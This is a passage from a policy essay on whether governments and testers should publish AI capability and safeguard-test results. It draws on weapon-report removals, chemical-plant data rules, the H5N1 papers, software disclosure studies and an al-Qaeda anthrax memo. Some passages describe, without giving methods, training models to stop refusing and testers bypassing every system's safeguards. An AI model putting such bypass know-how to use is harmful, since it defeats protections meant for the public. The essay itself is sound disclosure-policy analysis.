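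On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of these reports, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The Pentagon explained that foreign adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers would need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check.

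The worry is plausible, since one report might mention a radar that fails in heavy rain and another might mention a ship that depends on that radar. A human analyst could miss the connection among thousands of pages, but an AI system could check every pair of findings in an afternoon. Still, the Pentagon's statement, as Bloomberg quoted it, gave no example of such a profile. In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked what analysis had led to the decision and requested an answer by 26 August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the case as a hazard because no AI-driven harm had occurred.

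Critics also think the removal was illegal. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, cites two laws. One requires the office to give Congress an annual report that is unclassified and needs no controls on who may read it. The other requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. Greg Williams of POGO told Bloomberg that he didn't see how the Pentagon could avoid such plain requirements without involving Congress. The Pentagon replied, according to Bloomberg, that defence partners could still read the reports on a secure site, but this doesn't address the duty to publish them.

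The Pentagon didn't claim to have classified the reports, so section 1.7(e) was not a stated reason for the decision. It would also have been awkward to apply. Under the 2009 order, an agency that wants to reclassify information it has declassified and released must be able to recover it without drawing undue attention. That rule doesn't cover reports that were never secret, but the practical problem is the same, because nobody can quietly recover documents that have been on a public website for years.

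The office didn't remove all of the reports from its own website. POGO found that the office had taken down the links, but that on 17 August the files were still there for anyone who knew the addresses or could find them with a search engine. When Responsible Statecraft asked about this for *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, a Pentagon official didn't deny that the addresses still worked and didn't say whether future reports would be public. POGO then collected the reports in its own archive, together with the office's lists of the weapons it oversees, so anyone who wants to run all 25 years of reports through an AI system can now get them in one place.

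This was at least the third time the office had restricted its reports. Officials also took them offline after September 2001, briefly according to Bloomberg. The restriction may have lasted longer, because a Pentagon spokeswoman later told the Center for Public Integrity that the office hadn't posted the report online "since after 2001", even though two outside groups had put material from it on their websites. About two decades later, the office cut information from its annual report that it had previously published. It reversed that decision a year after members of Congress objected, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023).

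Critics suspect that the aim in 2026 was to avoid scrutiny. The Pentagon had already cut the office's civilian positions from 126 to 30, and earlier that year other officials had blocked the public release of an audit of the F-35 fighter. An analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense told Military Times that it was suspicious to gut the office before proposing a huge rise in military spending. None of this proves that the security concern was insincere, but the officials who judged the reports too dangerous to publish work for the department that the reports embarrass, and outsiders have no analysis to check.

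### When combining is cheap

The Pentagon's reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants to withhold an aggregate of AI results but leave the individual results public. If AI makes it cheap to combine information, an attacker can rebuild the aggregate. Suppose a person would need 40 hours at $50 an hour to find the published results for 12 models and put them in a table. An attacker without the finished table would have to spend $2,000 to rebuild it. If an AI agent can do the same work for $20, withholding the table adds only $20 to the attacker's costs.

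An attacker will either test the models or rebuild the table, whichever is cheaper. In the biology example, the table saved a novice $55,000 compared with testing. If he can rebuild it for $20, the official copy saves him only $20. Officials can therefore expect less benefit from withholding a dangerous collection the more confident they are that AI can assemble it from public information.

They can avoid this by withholding the parts too, as the Pentagon tried to do, but that harms the public much more. A hospital or a customer that never looks at a table of 30 models may still need the report on the one it uses. California requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a federal official can't withdraw what a British institute or a university has published. Deciding where to stop is also hard, because a price list, a release date or a complaint on a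 forum could each complete somebody's mosaic.

Quist would look for the key piece and protect only that. For AI results, the key piece would often be the measured strength of one product's safeguards, until its developer has had time to fix them. Everyone who holds the figure, including the developer, the testers and any institute, would have to keep it private. This is a lot to ask, but much less than keeping every test score secret.

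An official table has some value to an attacker even when its parts are public, because a rebuilt copy may be wrong. A copy based on OpenAI's virology scores for o1 and o3 would have been. Experts at a government institute would be more likely to notice that published scores came from different versions of a test. Because the compiler has added this judgement, even Quist's rule would let officials consider withholding it.

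Withholding a collection works best when an attacker can't get the parts at all, for example when a government has tested unreleased models and published nothing. But in that case, officials can justify keeping the collection secret because its parts are secret, and they don't need the mosaic argument.

### Putting a mosaic claim to the test

Pozen complained that nobody could disprove a mosaic claim. A study from RAND, a research institute that often works for the US government, suggests that people can at least test one. After September 2001, federal agencies took some maps and other geographic data offline in case terrorists used them. The RAND study, *Mapping the Risks* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), examined how much the data would help terrorists.

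They began with what an attacker would need to know to choose a target and plan an attack. They then surveyed the geographic data that federal agencies had made public. For each dataset, they considered whether it would help with either task and whether an attacker could get the same information elsewhere, for example from a commercial map or by visiting the site. They also wanted agencies to weigh what the public would lose if access were restricted.

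A study of 629 federal datasets found that fewer than 6% (at most 37) seemed potentially useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% (at most six) seemed both useful and unique. It found none that an attacker would need. Much of what an attacker would want to know, such as the layout inside a building or the habits of its guards, isn't on public maps.

The ratings were the researchers' judgements, and nobody checked them against what attackers do. Because the team rated datasets individually, it could also have missed two unremarkable datasets that were dangerous together. The study is therefore better evidence about individual datasets than about combinations of them. It also predates AI systems that could search all 629 datasets for connections. Even so, it gave officials a short list of datasets to debate one by one, instead of a general fear.

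Nobody appears to have published a similar study of AI results. Researchers have measured how much models help people with dangerous tasks, but not how much published information about those models helps someone choose which to use. A version of RAND's method would take fairly little work. Reviewers could check whether each entry in an aggregate would help an attacker choose a model or method, and whether it was available elsewhere. If 560 of 600 entries already appeared in company reports, and only five of the other 40 revealed a weak safeguard, officials would have five entries to consider withholding.

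To catch harmful combinations, researchers would have to test the table as a whole. They could ask teams of testers to find a model that would complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Some teams would get the full table, some the table without the names, and some only the separate company reports and an AI agent to search them. If the teams with the reports finished as quickly as those with the full table, withholding the table would protect very little. If the teams with the full table were much faster than both other groups, and those without the names had no advantage over those with the reports, officials could withhold the names and publish the rest.

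## How restricting generated information differs from restricting collected information

Whether a restriction works depends partly on where the information comes from. A model's score on a hacking test is generated information. It doesn't exist until someone runs the test, and at first only the tester has it. The prices and release dates of 12 models are collected information. They are already in public records, so someone who compiles them and keeps the list private can't stop others from making the same list.

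A table of test results is both generated and collected information, because testers generated the scores and a compiler collected them. Anyone who wants to restrict the table can therefore act when a tester runs the test, when the tester reports the result, or when someone compiles the results.

### Where a restriction can act

Suppose a developer, a government institute and a university all want to test the same model. Before release, the developer can refuse the institute access, or grant it on the condition that the institute keeps its results confidential. That agreement doesn't bind the university, which can buy access after release like any other customer. Once all three have published their results, the only restriction left is a ban on compiling them, which would have to apply to everyone who can read the three publications.

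Early restrictions are easier to enforce, but they sacrifice more useful information. If nobody runs the test, even the developer doesn't learn what its model can do. If the institute runs it and keeps the result confidential, officials and the developer can still act on it. A ban on compiling results leaves them all public, so readers lose only the comparison, which a determined reader can redo.

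### Five differences

| | Generated test result | Collected table |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the first copy | The tester, and whoever gave the tester access | Whoever compiles it, but the sources stay where they were |
| Whether others can obtain the same thing | Only with access to the model and some skill | Yes, as long as the parts are public |
| What that costs them | A few dollars for an easy test, far more for a hard one; some versions of a model are not for sale at any price | Some hours of work, or much less with an AI agent |
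| How fast it goes out of date | The score stays true of that version, but matters less as other models catch up | One new model or improved safeguard makes it incomplete or wrong |
| Which legal powers apply | Contract, trade secrecy, classification, exemptions from disclosure law | Mostly rules that bind officials |

Someone who wants to repeat a test needn't copy it exactly. If a foreign intelligence service can use a model, it can write its own tasks to find out whether the model can attack power stations, so keeping the institute's questions secret won't hide the answer for long. The service's score won't be comparable with the institute's, but the service may not care.

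Different parts of the same evaluation also stay dangerous for different lengths of time. A finding that a model has weak safeguards stops being useful to an attacker once the developer fixes them, but a transcript containing a working laboratory method could still be dangerous in ten years. A single secrecy period would be too long for the finding or too short for the transcript.

The legal powers are strongest against people who received the information in confidence. American trade secret law can protect an unpublished score, and even a private compilation, if the information is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But the law allows independent discovery, so it doesn't stop a customer from running a similar test. Classification can cover the results of the NSA's benchmark but not a university's own table. An exemption from disclosure law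 is weaker still, because it lets an agency refuse a request but doesn't prevent anyone outside the agency from publishing the same facts.

Congress could try to restrict private researchers directly. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a paper on how to write AI laws that courts will uphold, examines the litigation risks of a scheme for classifying AI research, including the risk that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A ban on tabulating published scores would presumably be harder to defend in court than a ban on leaking secret ones, since the person compiling them has broken no promise and revealed nothing new.

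### The chemical plants

The US government has restricted a collection in this way for more than 25 years. Plants that hold large quantities of very dangerous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. One part of the plan estimates what would happen in an accident, including how far a gas cloud could travel and how many people live within that distance. More than 15,000 plants had to file plans, and the agency designed an electronic form so it could publish them all online.

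The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search the country anonymously for the best plant to attack. The EPA posted the plans without the accident estimates, but the Freedom of Information Act would still have required it to release the estimates and any database it built from them. In August 1999, U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) removed that requirement.

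The law forbade officials at every level of government, their contractors and approved researchers from releasing the estimates or the database. Congress also explicitly barred them from releasing one kind of aggregate, state or national rankings of named plants derived from the estimates. Courts could fine people up to $1 million a year for deliberately breaking the rule, but couldn't imprison them.

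Congress left the individual pieces of information fairly open. A plant could publish its own estimates, and by August 2000 about 1,000 had told the EPA that they had done so without restriction. States could publish data collected under their own laws. Officials could describe the estimates to residents as long as they didn't release the plans or the database. Most plants had to hold a public meeting about the local risks, though small businesses could post a summary instead.

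The law also required the president to assess the risks and benefits of putting the estimates online, and then to write rules. The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the collection would give terrorists "one-stop shopping" for targets, and that anonymous access over the internet was the greatest danger. The final rule, Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), provided for at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Each month, a visitor could read the estimates for up to 10 plants anywhere in the U.S., taking notes by hand but not making copies. According to OMB.report, a website that reproduces federal paperwork filings, the government set up 55 of these rooms. People could also enter an address online to find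 out whether a chemical accident might affect it.

The monthly limit hardly affects a resident with three plants nearby, who can read about all three in one visit and compare them with seven others. Someone who wanted to read about all 15,000 plants would need 125 years. A group of 125 people could finish in a year, but each would have to visit at least 12 times, and there is a record of who has read what.

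Critics of the rule objected that outsiders could already calculate similar estimates from public information, and that some organisations had published their own databases. The Department of Justice and EPA acknowledged this, but replied that the calculations took considerable effort and skill, and that the results were often wrong because outsiders lacked details about each site. They reasoned the same way about visitors' notes. Someone could post notes online, but readers wouldn't trust them as they would a government document, and typing up enough of them to make a large database would take a lot of time. The argument was reasonable in 2000. AI has since made the typing and some of the calculation much easier, although it can't supply site details that nobody has published.

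### What the chemical law achieved and cost

The restriction is still in place. EPA's web page *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, updated in July 2026, directs people to the reading rooms for the accident estimates.

Nobody can show that the law prevented an attack. In 2000 officials knew of no successful attempt to cause a mass release at an American plant, though police had stopped two recent plots. Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research*, cite research that found no terrorist attack on North American process plants since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. This period without attacks began about two decades before the law, so it can't be credited to the law. But the complete official estimates weren't online in those decades either, so the lack of attacks doesn't show that posting them would have been safe.

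Restricting the information was likely to lead to more accidents. In its own assessment of the benefits, the government concluded that disclosure would probably significantly reduce the number and severity of accidental releases, because neighbours and journalists would put pressure on dangerous plants. Its evidence came from a public register of toxic emissions. Plants that the press had labelled the worst polluters later cut their emissions more than others did. Some commenters credited economic incentives and other regulations instead. The agencies accepted that there were several causes, but pointed out that the pattern also held among plants in the same industry and among smaller polluters that had received bad press. This is decent evidence that publicity changes behaviour, but it concerns routine pollution, and a rare accident might not attract the same attention.

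The agencies admitted that they didn't have enough data to estimate how many lives either policy would save. They chose restriction partly because an attack would be so destructive, and partly because the danger would begin on the day of publication while the safety benefits would take time. The argument about timing is much weaker for a rule that lasts 26 years, because even slow benefits would have had time to appear. Congress required the president to reconsider the rules within six years, but the reading rooms still exist.

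The less sensitive parts of the plans are still in dispute. In March 2024 the EPA introduced an online tool that showed, among other things, which regulated chemicals each plant held. The agency had taken it down by late April 2025, when the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters asked for it back (*Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool*, 2025). In 2026 the EPA proposed a version without a map that people could search only by county or plant name, according to the National Law Review.

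Both sides dislike the proposal. Chernila and Pacenza, who work with a network that campaigns for access to environmental data, want the full tool. They quote the EPA as saying it knows of no new data linking disclosure of sensitive parts of the plans to crime or deliberate releases. They also note that the plan for a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, was offline when the refinery exploded in March 2026. People could still have requested the plan in other ways, but visiting a reading room is little help to someone deciding whether to evacuate.

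In *EPA's Proposed Rule Change Will Put National Security at Risk*, Bean and Kolodny (2026) think the EPA is proposing to publish too much. Both used to work on protecting infrastructure at the Department of Homeland Security. They would give neighbours the names of nearby chemicals and advice on what to do in an emergency, but they object to any searchable national database because a hostile state would no longer have to assemble one itself. Restricting searches to one county at a time would do little to prevent this. The United States has about 3,100 counties, so a program that ran one search every five seconds could cover them all in less than four and a half hours. The reading rooms are harder to exploit because each reader has to come in person and can see information on only 10 plants a month. A website could set a similar limit by requiring an account and capping searches, but then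 people could no longer use it anonymously.

### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu concerned results that only two research teams had. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Until then, nobody knew for sure that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

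In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the papers. It wanted the journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that someone could use to recreate the virus. Selected scientists would receive the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The advice wasn't binding. But the National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, agreed with it in December, and the journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

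The board met again at the end of March 2012. By then the World Health Organization had held a meeting on the studies, and both teams had clarified their results and revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the members voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full, and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish his data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

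The majority gave three main reasons. They thought the revised papers wouldn't enable anyone to do harm in the near future. They also thought the results could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus and plan vaccine stocks. And they worried that if the United States withheld useful findings, countries where the virus was circulating might become less willing to cooperate.

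The six dissenters read the same paper by Fouchier and thought it would be immediately useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. They also doubted the near-term benefits, since the existing surveillance system was poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Outsiders couldn't fully judge who was right, because the board had also seen unpublished data on the virus and received a classified briefing.

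The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, according to Medical Xpress' *U.S. gives green light to publish controversial bird flu research* (2012), and the journals published both papers that year. The restriction delayed the papers by about four months, which gave the researchers time to explain their results more clearly and the board time to correct its first impression of the danger. But health officials without access to the papers had to wait for information that the majority considered useful. Nobody appears to have measured whether the delay harmed surveillance or hindered anyone with bad intentions.

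The episode shows how easily people can hold back generated information at first. Two laboratories and two journals had the papers, so non-binding advice was enough. To keep the chemical database offline, Congress had to threaten officials across the country with fines. But the advantage was probably temporary. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, and it expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments. Another team would not have needed the unpublished papers, though it would have needed skill, money and a secure laboratory.

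Sharing the details with selected scientists proved harder. In March the board was still calling for a workable way to give sensitive findings to people who needed them, and it described many of the obstacles as legal. Supporters of tiered access to AI results face the same problem if they wait for a dangerous result before making the arrangements.

The board also concluded that officials should look for dangers early in a project, while they can still change it, rather than when a paper is ready to print. This applies less well to AI, because skipping a test doesn't remove a model's abilities. The closest parallel is elicitation. Testers who train a model to stop refusing requests, or to get better at hacking, create a more dangerous model than the original and have to guard it as well as their results.

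### How long a result can stay secret

Before a company releases a model, only the company and the people it invites can test it. After release, anyone with an account can repeat many of the tests, but only on the version with safeguards. Outsiders can estimate what the model could do without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues did, or use tricks to bypass them, but both methods can understate the model's ability.

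This changes when an open-weight model of similar ability appears. Anyone with enough computing power can download it, train it to stop refusing and test it. They still won't know exactly what the closed model can do, but a wrongdoer would have little reason to care because he could use the open one.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July UK AISI estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks.

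These figures allow an estimate of how long secrecy can keep a result from outsiders. Suppose the government gets a model 30 days before release, as Executive Order 14409 allows, and finishes its tests in 10 days. It then has the results 20 days before outsiders can use the model. Suppose also that outsiders need 14 days after release to run similar tests, and that each month has 30 days.

| Result | Days before release | Open-weight lag | Days to repeat the test | Total |
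|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 20 | None | 14 | 34 days |
| Safeguards off, four-month lag | 20 | 120 | 14 | 154 days |
| Safeguards off, seven-month lag | 20 | 210 | 14 | 244 days |

Withholding results therefore gains about five weeks for the version with safeguards and five to eight months for the version without them. If the company first gives the model to trusted partners for 30 days, the public gets it later, so each total rises by 30 days. If the company publishes its own results for the version without safeguards on release day, as OpenAI did for o1, the last two totals fall to 20 days.

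On these assumptions, a government that kept such scores secret for a year would gain little from the last four months. Officials who wanted to delay publication could set the end date at eight months and extend it if no open-weight model had caught up. They would need a separate rule for transcripts.

The estimate is rough, because the overall lag is an average across many abilities and the hacking figure covers only two models. The lag in biology could be quite different, particularly if developers of open-weight models leave dangerous material out of the training data. The lag also shrinks whenever a company releases the weights of a stronger model. Officials would do better to check what the latest open-weight models can do than to rely on a fixed number of months.

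Delaying the release of a table made entirely from public results achieves almost nothing, because an AI agent can rebuild the table on the day the last result appears. The table also loses value faster than the chemical database did. A chemical plant stays in the same place for decades, so a list of the most dangerous plants remains useful to a terrorist for years, while a list of AI models with weak safeguards may be wrong after the next update.

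### When the model writes the secret

Debates about restricting AI information sometimes involve export controls, which apply to technical information that a model writes for a user. For example, someone in a restricted country might ask an American model for the design of a radar part. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing US rules already cover the answer. One set controls technical data about weapons, and another controls technology for dual-use goods. Both depend on what the information is for, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

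The Law Reform Institute, whose work the article describes, tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of military equipment. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, though not necessarily the same one. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to get around the safeguards. They didn't build anything from the answers, so the tests don't show whether the information would work.

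The institute published its overall finding but withheld the categories it had tested, so as not to show people how to get around the rules. The models' answers may be controlled information, while the categories and the finding are capability information. The institute had to decide separately whether to publish each of them.

Export rules don't settle those decisions, mainly because a statement about an ability doesn't normally contain the technical information the rules control. A report that a model can design a radar part, or scores 70% on a test of radar engineering, doesn't explain how to build the part, but a transcript containing the design might. A US institute could need an export licence to send that transcript to UK AISI, even if it could freely send the score.

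Both sets of rules also exempt information that is already public, although they define this differently. Just Security argues that a model's answer often doesn't qualify, because the model writes it for one person and may combine scattered facts into something nobody has published before. That argument doesn't apply to an evaluation on a public website, which anyone can read.

The two debates also concern different parties. The article treats the developer of a closed model as the exporter, because the developer decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has. A capability report may come from a university with no control over either. The developer can block users in restricted countries and the university can withdraw its report, but neither step limits access to the information the other provides.

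Export officials do need capability information. Just Security recommends that they concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and consider whether foreign models can already produce the same information, since controlling an American model achieves less if a Chinese one gives similar answers. To find out, they would have to compare American and foreign models on the same tasks. They could do this with confidential results, so their need for a comparison isn't a reason to publish it.

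Published results could still affect which models the government controls. The law firm Jones Walker says export risk now depends on what an AI model can do as well as on chips. A developer might therefore want to withhold a high score to keep officials from restricting sales of its model, whether or not the score would help an attacker.

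## Do attackers or defenders gain more from the information?

Attackers can read a published finding as soon as defenders can, so whether to publish depends partly on which side can do more with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes factors for judging this. They were meant for AI research papers but also fit test results.

### When publication favours defenders

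Suppose a locksmith discovers that a bent paperclip opens a popular brand of lock. If the locksmith publishes the trick, burglars gain little if they already know it or would soon find it themselves. Most burglars would also gain little if the trick took years of practice.

Publication helps defenders only if someone responds, such as the manufacturer or the locks' owners, and a working fix gets installed. If that takes a locksmith's visit to each of a million homes, many will stay exposed for years.

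Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, because a software company can usually write a patch and send it out over the internet. But they object to applying this conclusion in debates about AI research, since the balance between attackers and defenders varies by field. For example, nobody can send out a patch that protects people from a new pathogen.

The framework lists what to consider but doesn't produce a score. Two people can agree that attackers would eventually learn the information but disagree about whether that would take a week or three years, and the decision may depend on who is right.

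### A trend, a comparison and a list of failures

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the kind of capability information. The table below applies the factors to a trend line like the UK institute's, to a comparison that names Model B as capable and poorly protected, and to a list of prompts that get past Model B's safeguards.

| | Trend line | Named comparison | List of safeguard failures |
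|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Mostly, by trying new models as they come out | Yes, if they can afford to test several models | Some would, by trial and error or from each other |
| Can they use it? | Barely, because it names no model or target | Yes, by choosing B | Yes, at once |
| Who can respond? | Thousands of organisations that need to plan | B's developer, and customers who can switch | Almost nobody except B's developer |
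| Does a fix exist? | Only better security in general | Yes, stronger safeguards | Often, for the prompts on the list |
| How fast does it spread? | Over months or years | Over weeks or months | Within days, if the developer runs the model itself |

Publishing the trend line is easiest to justify, because attackers gain very little from it and too many defenders need it for anyone to notify them all privately.

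By contrast, publishing the list of failures right away helps many attackers and almost no defenders. Attackers could use it immediately, but only the model's developer can fix the problem, and the tester can write to that company directly. Once the developer has fixed the failures, publication becomes much safer, and other developers can check whether the same prompts work on their models.

Whether to publish the named comparison is harder to decide. Publishing it would warn customers in both fields, but it would save attackers much less searching in hacking than in biology, so the case for publishing is stronger in hacking. The decision also depends on how the developer would respond to a private letter. Public embarrassment might be needed if the company would ignore the letter, but not if it would strengthen B's safeguards.

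The answers change again if B is an open-weight model. Its developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so the last two factors count against publishing the failures. But anyone with a copy and some skill can train it to stop refusing, so the list gives attackers much less than it would for a closed model.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

The best measurements come from software security, because attempted break-ins are frequent enough to count. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used data from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, to count attempts to exploit each of 328 software flaws picked at random from a public database. The counts cover nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

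The study classified each flaw in each period as secret, published without a patch, or published with one. The secret flaws were known only in hindsight, because someone published them later.

Attackers often knew about flaws before they were published. The team recorded 153 cases of attacks, each covering one flaw in one period, and in 37 of them, about a quarter, the flaw was still secret. This share directly measures how often attackers learn of flaws without publication, though it covers only flaws that eventually became public.

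Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of disclosure in several ways. The figures below are changes in the number of attacks on each flaw, per computer per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Compare changes from one period to the next | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| Compare each flaw with itself, adjusting for date and location | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
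| Also allow for the time since publication and patching | A jump, then a gradual fall | About 31 fewer, then a gradual rise |

All three methods suggest that publishing a flaw increases attacks, at least at first. Their results differ on whether patching a known flaw then increases attacks further or reduces them. The figure of 31 is hard to take literally because the honeypots recorded an average of less than one attack per flaw per day.

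The first row also appears to contain an arithmetic error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation treats this as a rise. Correcting it would reduce the estimated effect of publishing to about 0.25 attacks a day and the estimated effect of patching to almost zero.

Patches can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the company changed. On average, the first attack came 16 days after a company published a flaw and a patch together, compared with 40 days when the flaw came out without a patch. Attackers target patched flaws because many users are slow to install the patch.

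Arora and colleagues acknowledge that only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few unusual ones could account for the results. They also note that honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation and record attempts, not damage. More attacks may do little harm if most users have already protected themselves.

A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared flaws disclosed immediately and in full with flaws disclosed through a more limited channel. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target systems, and it raised the risk of a first attack on any given day. But the total number of attacks didn't change, according to a Temple University course summary, because attackers started earlier and lost interest sooner. Earlier attacks are still worse for defenders, because more of them are unprotected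 in the early days.

### Faster patches

Publishing a flaw also puts pressure on the company that made the software to fix it. Arora, Telang and two colleagues measured this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and SecurityFocus, a security website. On any given day, a company that hadn't yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public.

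Whether faster patching outweighs the extra attacks depends on how many new attackers learn of the flaw from its publication. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, so users wait 100 days on average. If publication raises the chance to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days. If 10 attackers know the flaw while it is secret, they have 1,000 attacker-days in which to use it (10 × 100). If publication increases their number to 20, the total falls to 800 (20 × 40), but if it increases their number to 40, the total rises to 1,600 (40 × 40).

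In this example, publication reduces the total only if the number of attackers grows by a factor of less than 2.5. If users take another 30 days to install the patch, that limit falls to about 1.9 (130 ÷ 70).

Coordinated disclosure with a fixed publication date may bring much of the faster patching without the extra attackers. Arora and colleagues summarise an earlier theoretical paper in which Arora, Telang and Xu found that a well-chosen deadline could push companies to release patches in good time, and that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was best.

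These studies describe software from more than a decade ago. Many companies now install updates automatically, which helps defenders, but AI has probably helped attackers move faster too. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws as a common method of opportunistic criminals. The old gap of 16 days between a patch and the first attack may therefore be a poor guide to today's.

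### Why biology and AI safeguards may differ

The case for publishing software flaws depends heavily on being able to patch them. In biology, a publication that sped up the response by the same factor of 2.5 might still leave people exposed for years. A vaccine that would normally take five years to develop would still take two, and health services would then have to manufacture and deliver it. Better screening of DNA orders could come sooner, but it would affect only attackers who need to buy DNA.

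Biology also lacks an equivalent of the honeypot. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), a commentary on sharing information about AI threats, points out that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, whereas demonstrated biological misuse is rare. If disclosure doubled the rate of biological attacks from one in 1,000 years to one in 500, nobody could tell by counting attacks. Officials would have to rely on judgement, and a mistake could kill far more people than misjudging a software flaw.

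A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can change a safeguard, such as a filter, for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install a patch. This makes the case for disclosure stronger than it is for ordinary software.

Fixes are less reliable for AI models than for ordinary software, however. Correcting a faulty line of code usually closes the hole, but a model trained to refuse one harmful prompt may still answer a reworded version. UK AISI's testers eventually got around the safeguards of every system they examined. Disclosure may therefore lead to a long series of partial repairs, each giving attackers hints about what to try next. Stricter filters can also block legitimate users, such as a hospital chemist asking about a poison.

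When a finding concerns what a model can do, rather than how well its safeguards work, the developer may have no way to fix the problem. If a model is good at breaking into hospital networks, the developer can restrict who uses it, but the lasting remedy is for hospitals to secure their networks. That requires money and staff, and takes longer than the few days a filter change might need.

### What the al-Qaeda memo shows

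People who worry about warnings often cite an internal al-Qaeda message. In late 2001, Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul from a seller who said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. A US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used one of them, according to Taipei Times (2002).

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, had written to Atif about a book on such weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, reproduces part of the message. Zawahiri wrote that despite the danger of these weapons, his side had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", because its enemies kept worrying aloud that anyone could make them from easily available materials.

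He may have been thinking of William Cohen, then the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Someone in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of Cohen holding the bag.

The message is good evidence that a public warning can influence what a terrorist group considers. It is rare to have a senior member of such a group explain in private why he became interested in a weapon, and the writer had no obvious reason to lie to Atif.

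He may still have been wrong about the cause. Pita and Gunaratna report that al-Qaeda already had a committee on weapons of mass destruction when it formalised its structure in the early 1990s, years before Cohen's broadcast. George Tenet, a former CIA director, dated the group's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Cohen's warning may have revived an existing interest or directed it towards anthrax.

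The message also doesn't show that warnings help a group succeed. Zawahiri and Atif started their programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who attended or gathered information on a scientific conference in Europe and visited a high-security laboratory. He failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax and complained about lack of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

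His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced the group to abandon it. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was further along than intelligence agencies had first believed. Anthrax is common among Afghan cattle, so a trained microbiologist might have been able to isolate a dangerous strain locally. But the group never carried out an attack with what it made there.

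Aum Shinrikyo had much more money but did no better with anthrax. It obtained only a harmless strain used for vaccines, and the thick liquid it sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 mostly fell straight to the ground. Both groups easily learned that anthrax was dangerous but struggled to find the right strain and the right people.

AI could change this. Zawahiri told Atif that finding a specialist was the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. A model that could do some of the specialist's work would make the same burst of interest more dangerous than it was in 1999. Such a group would also have a reason to look for the model that did this best, and could identify it from a comparison that names models.

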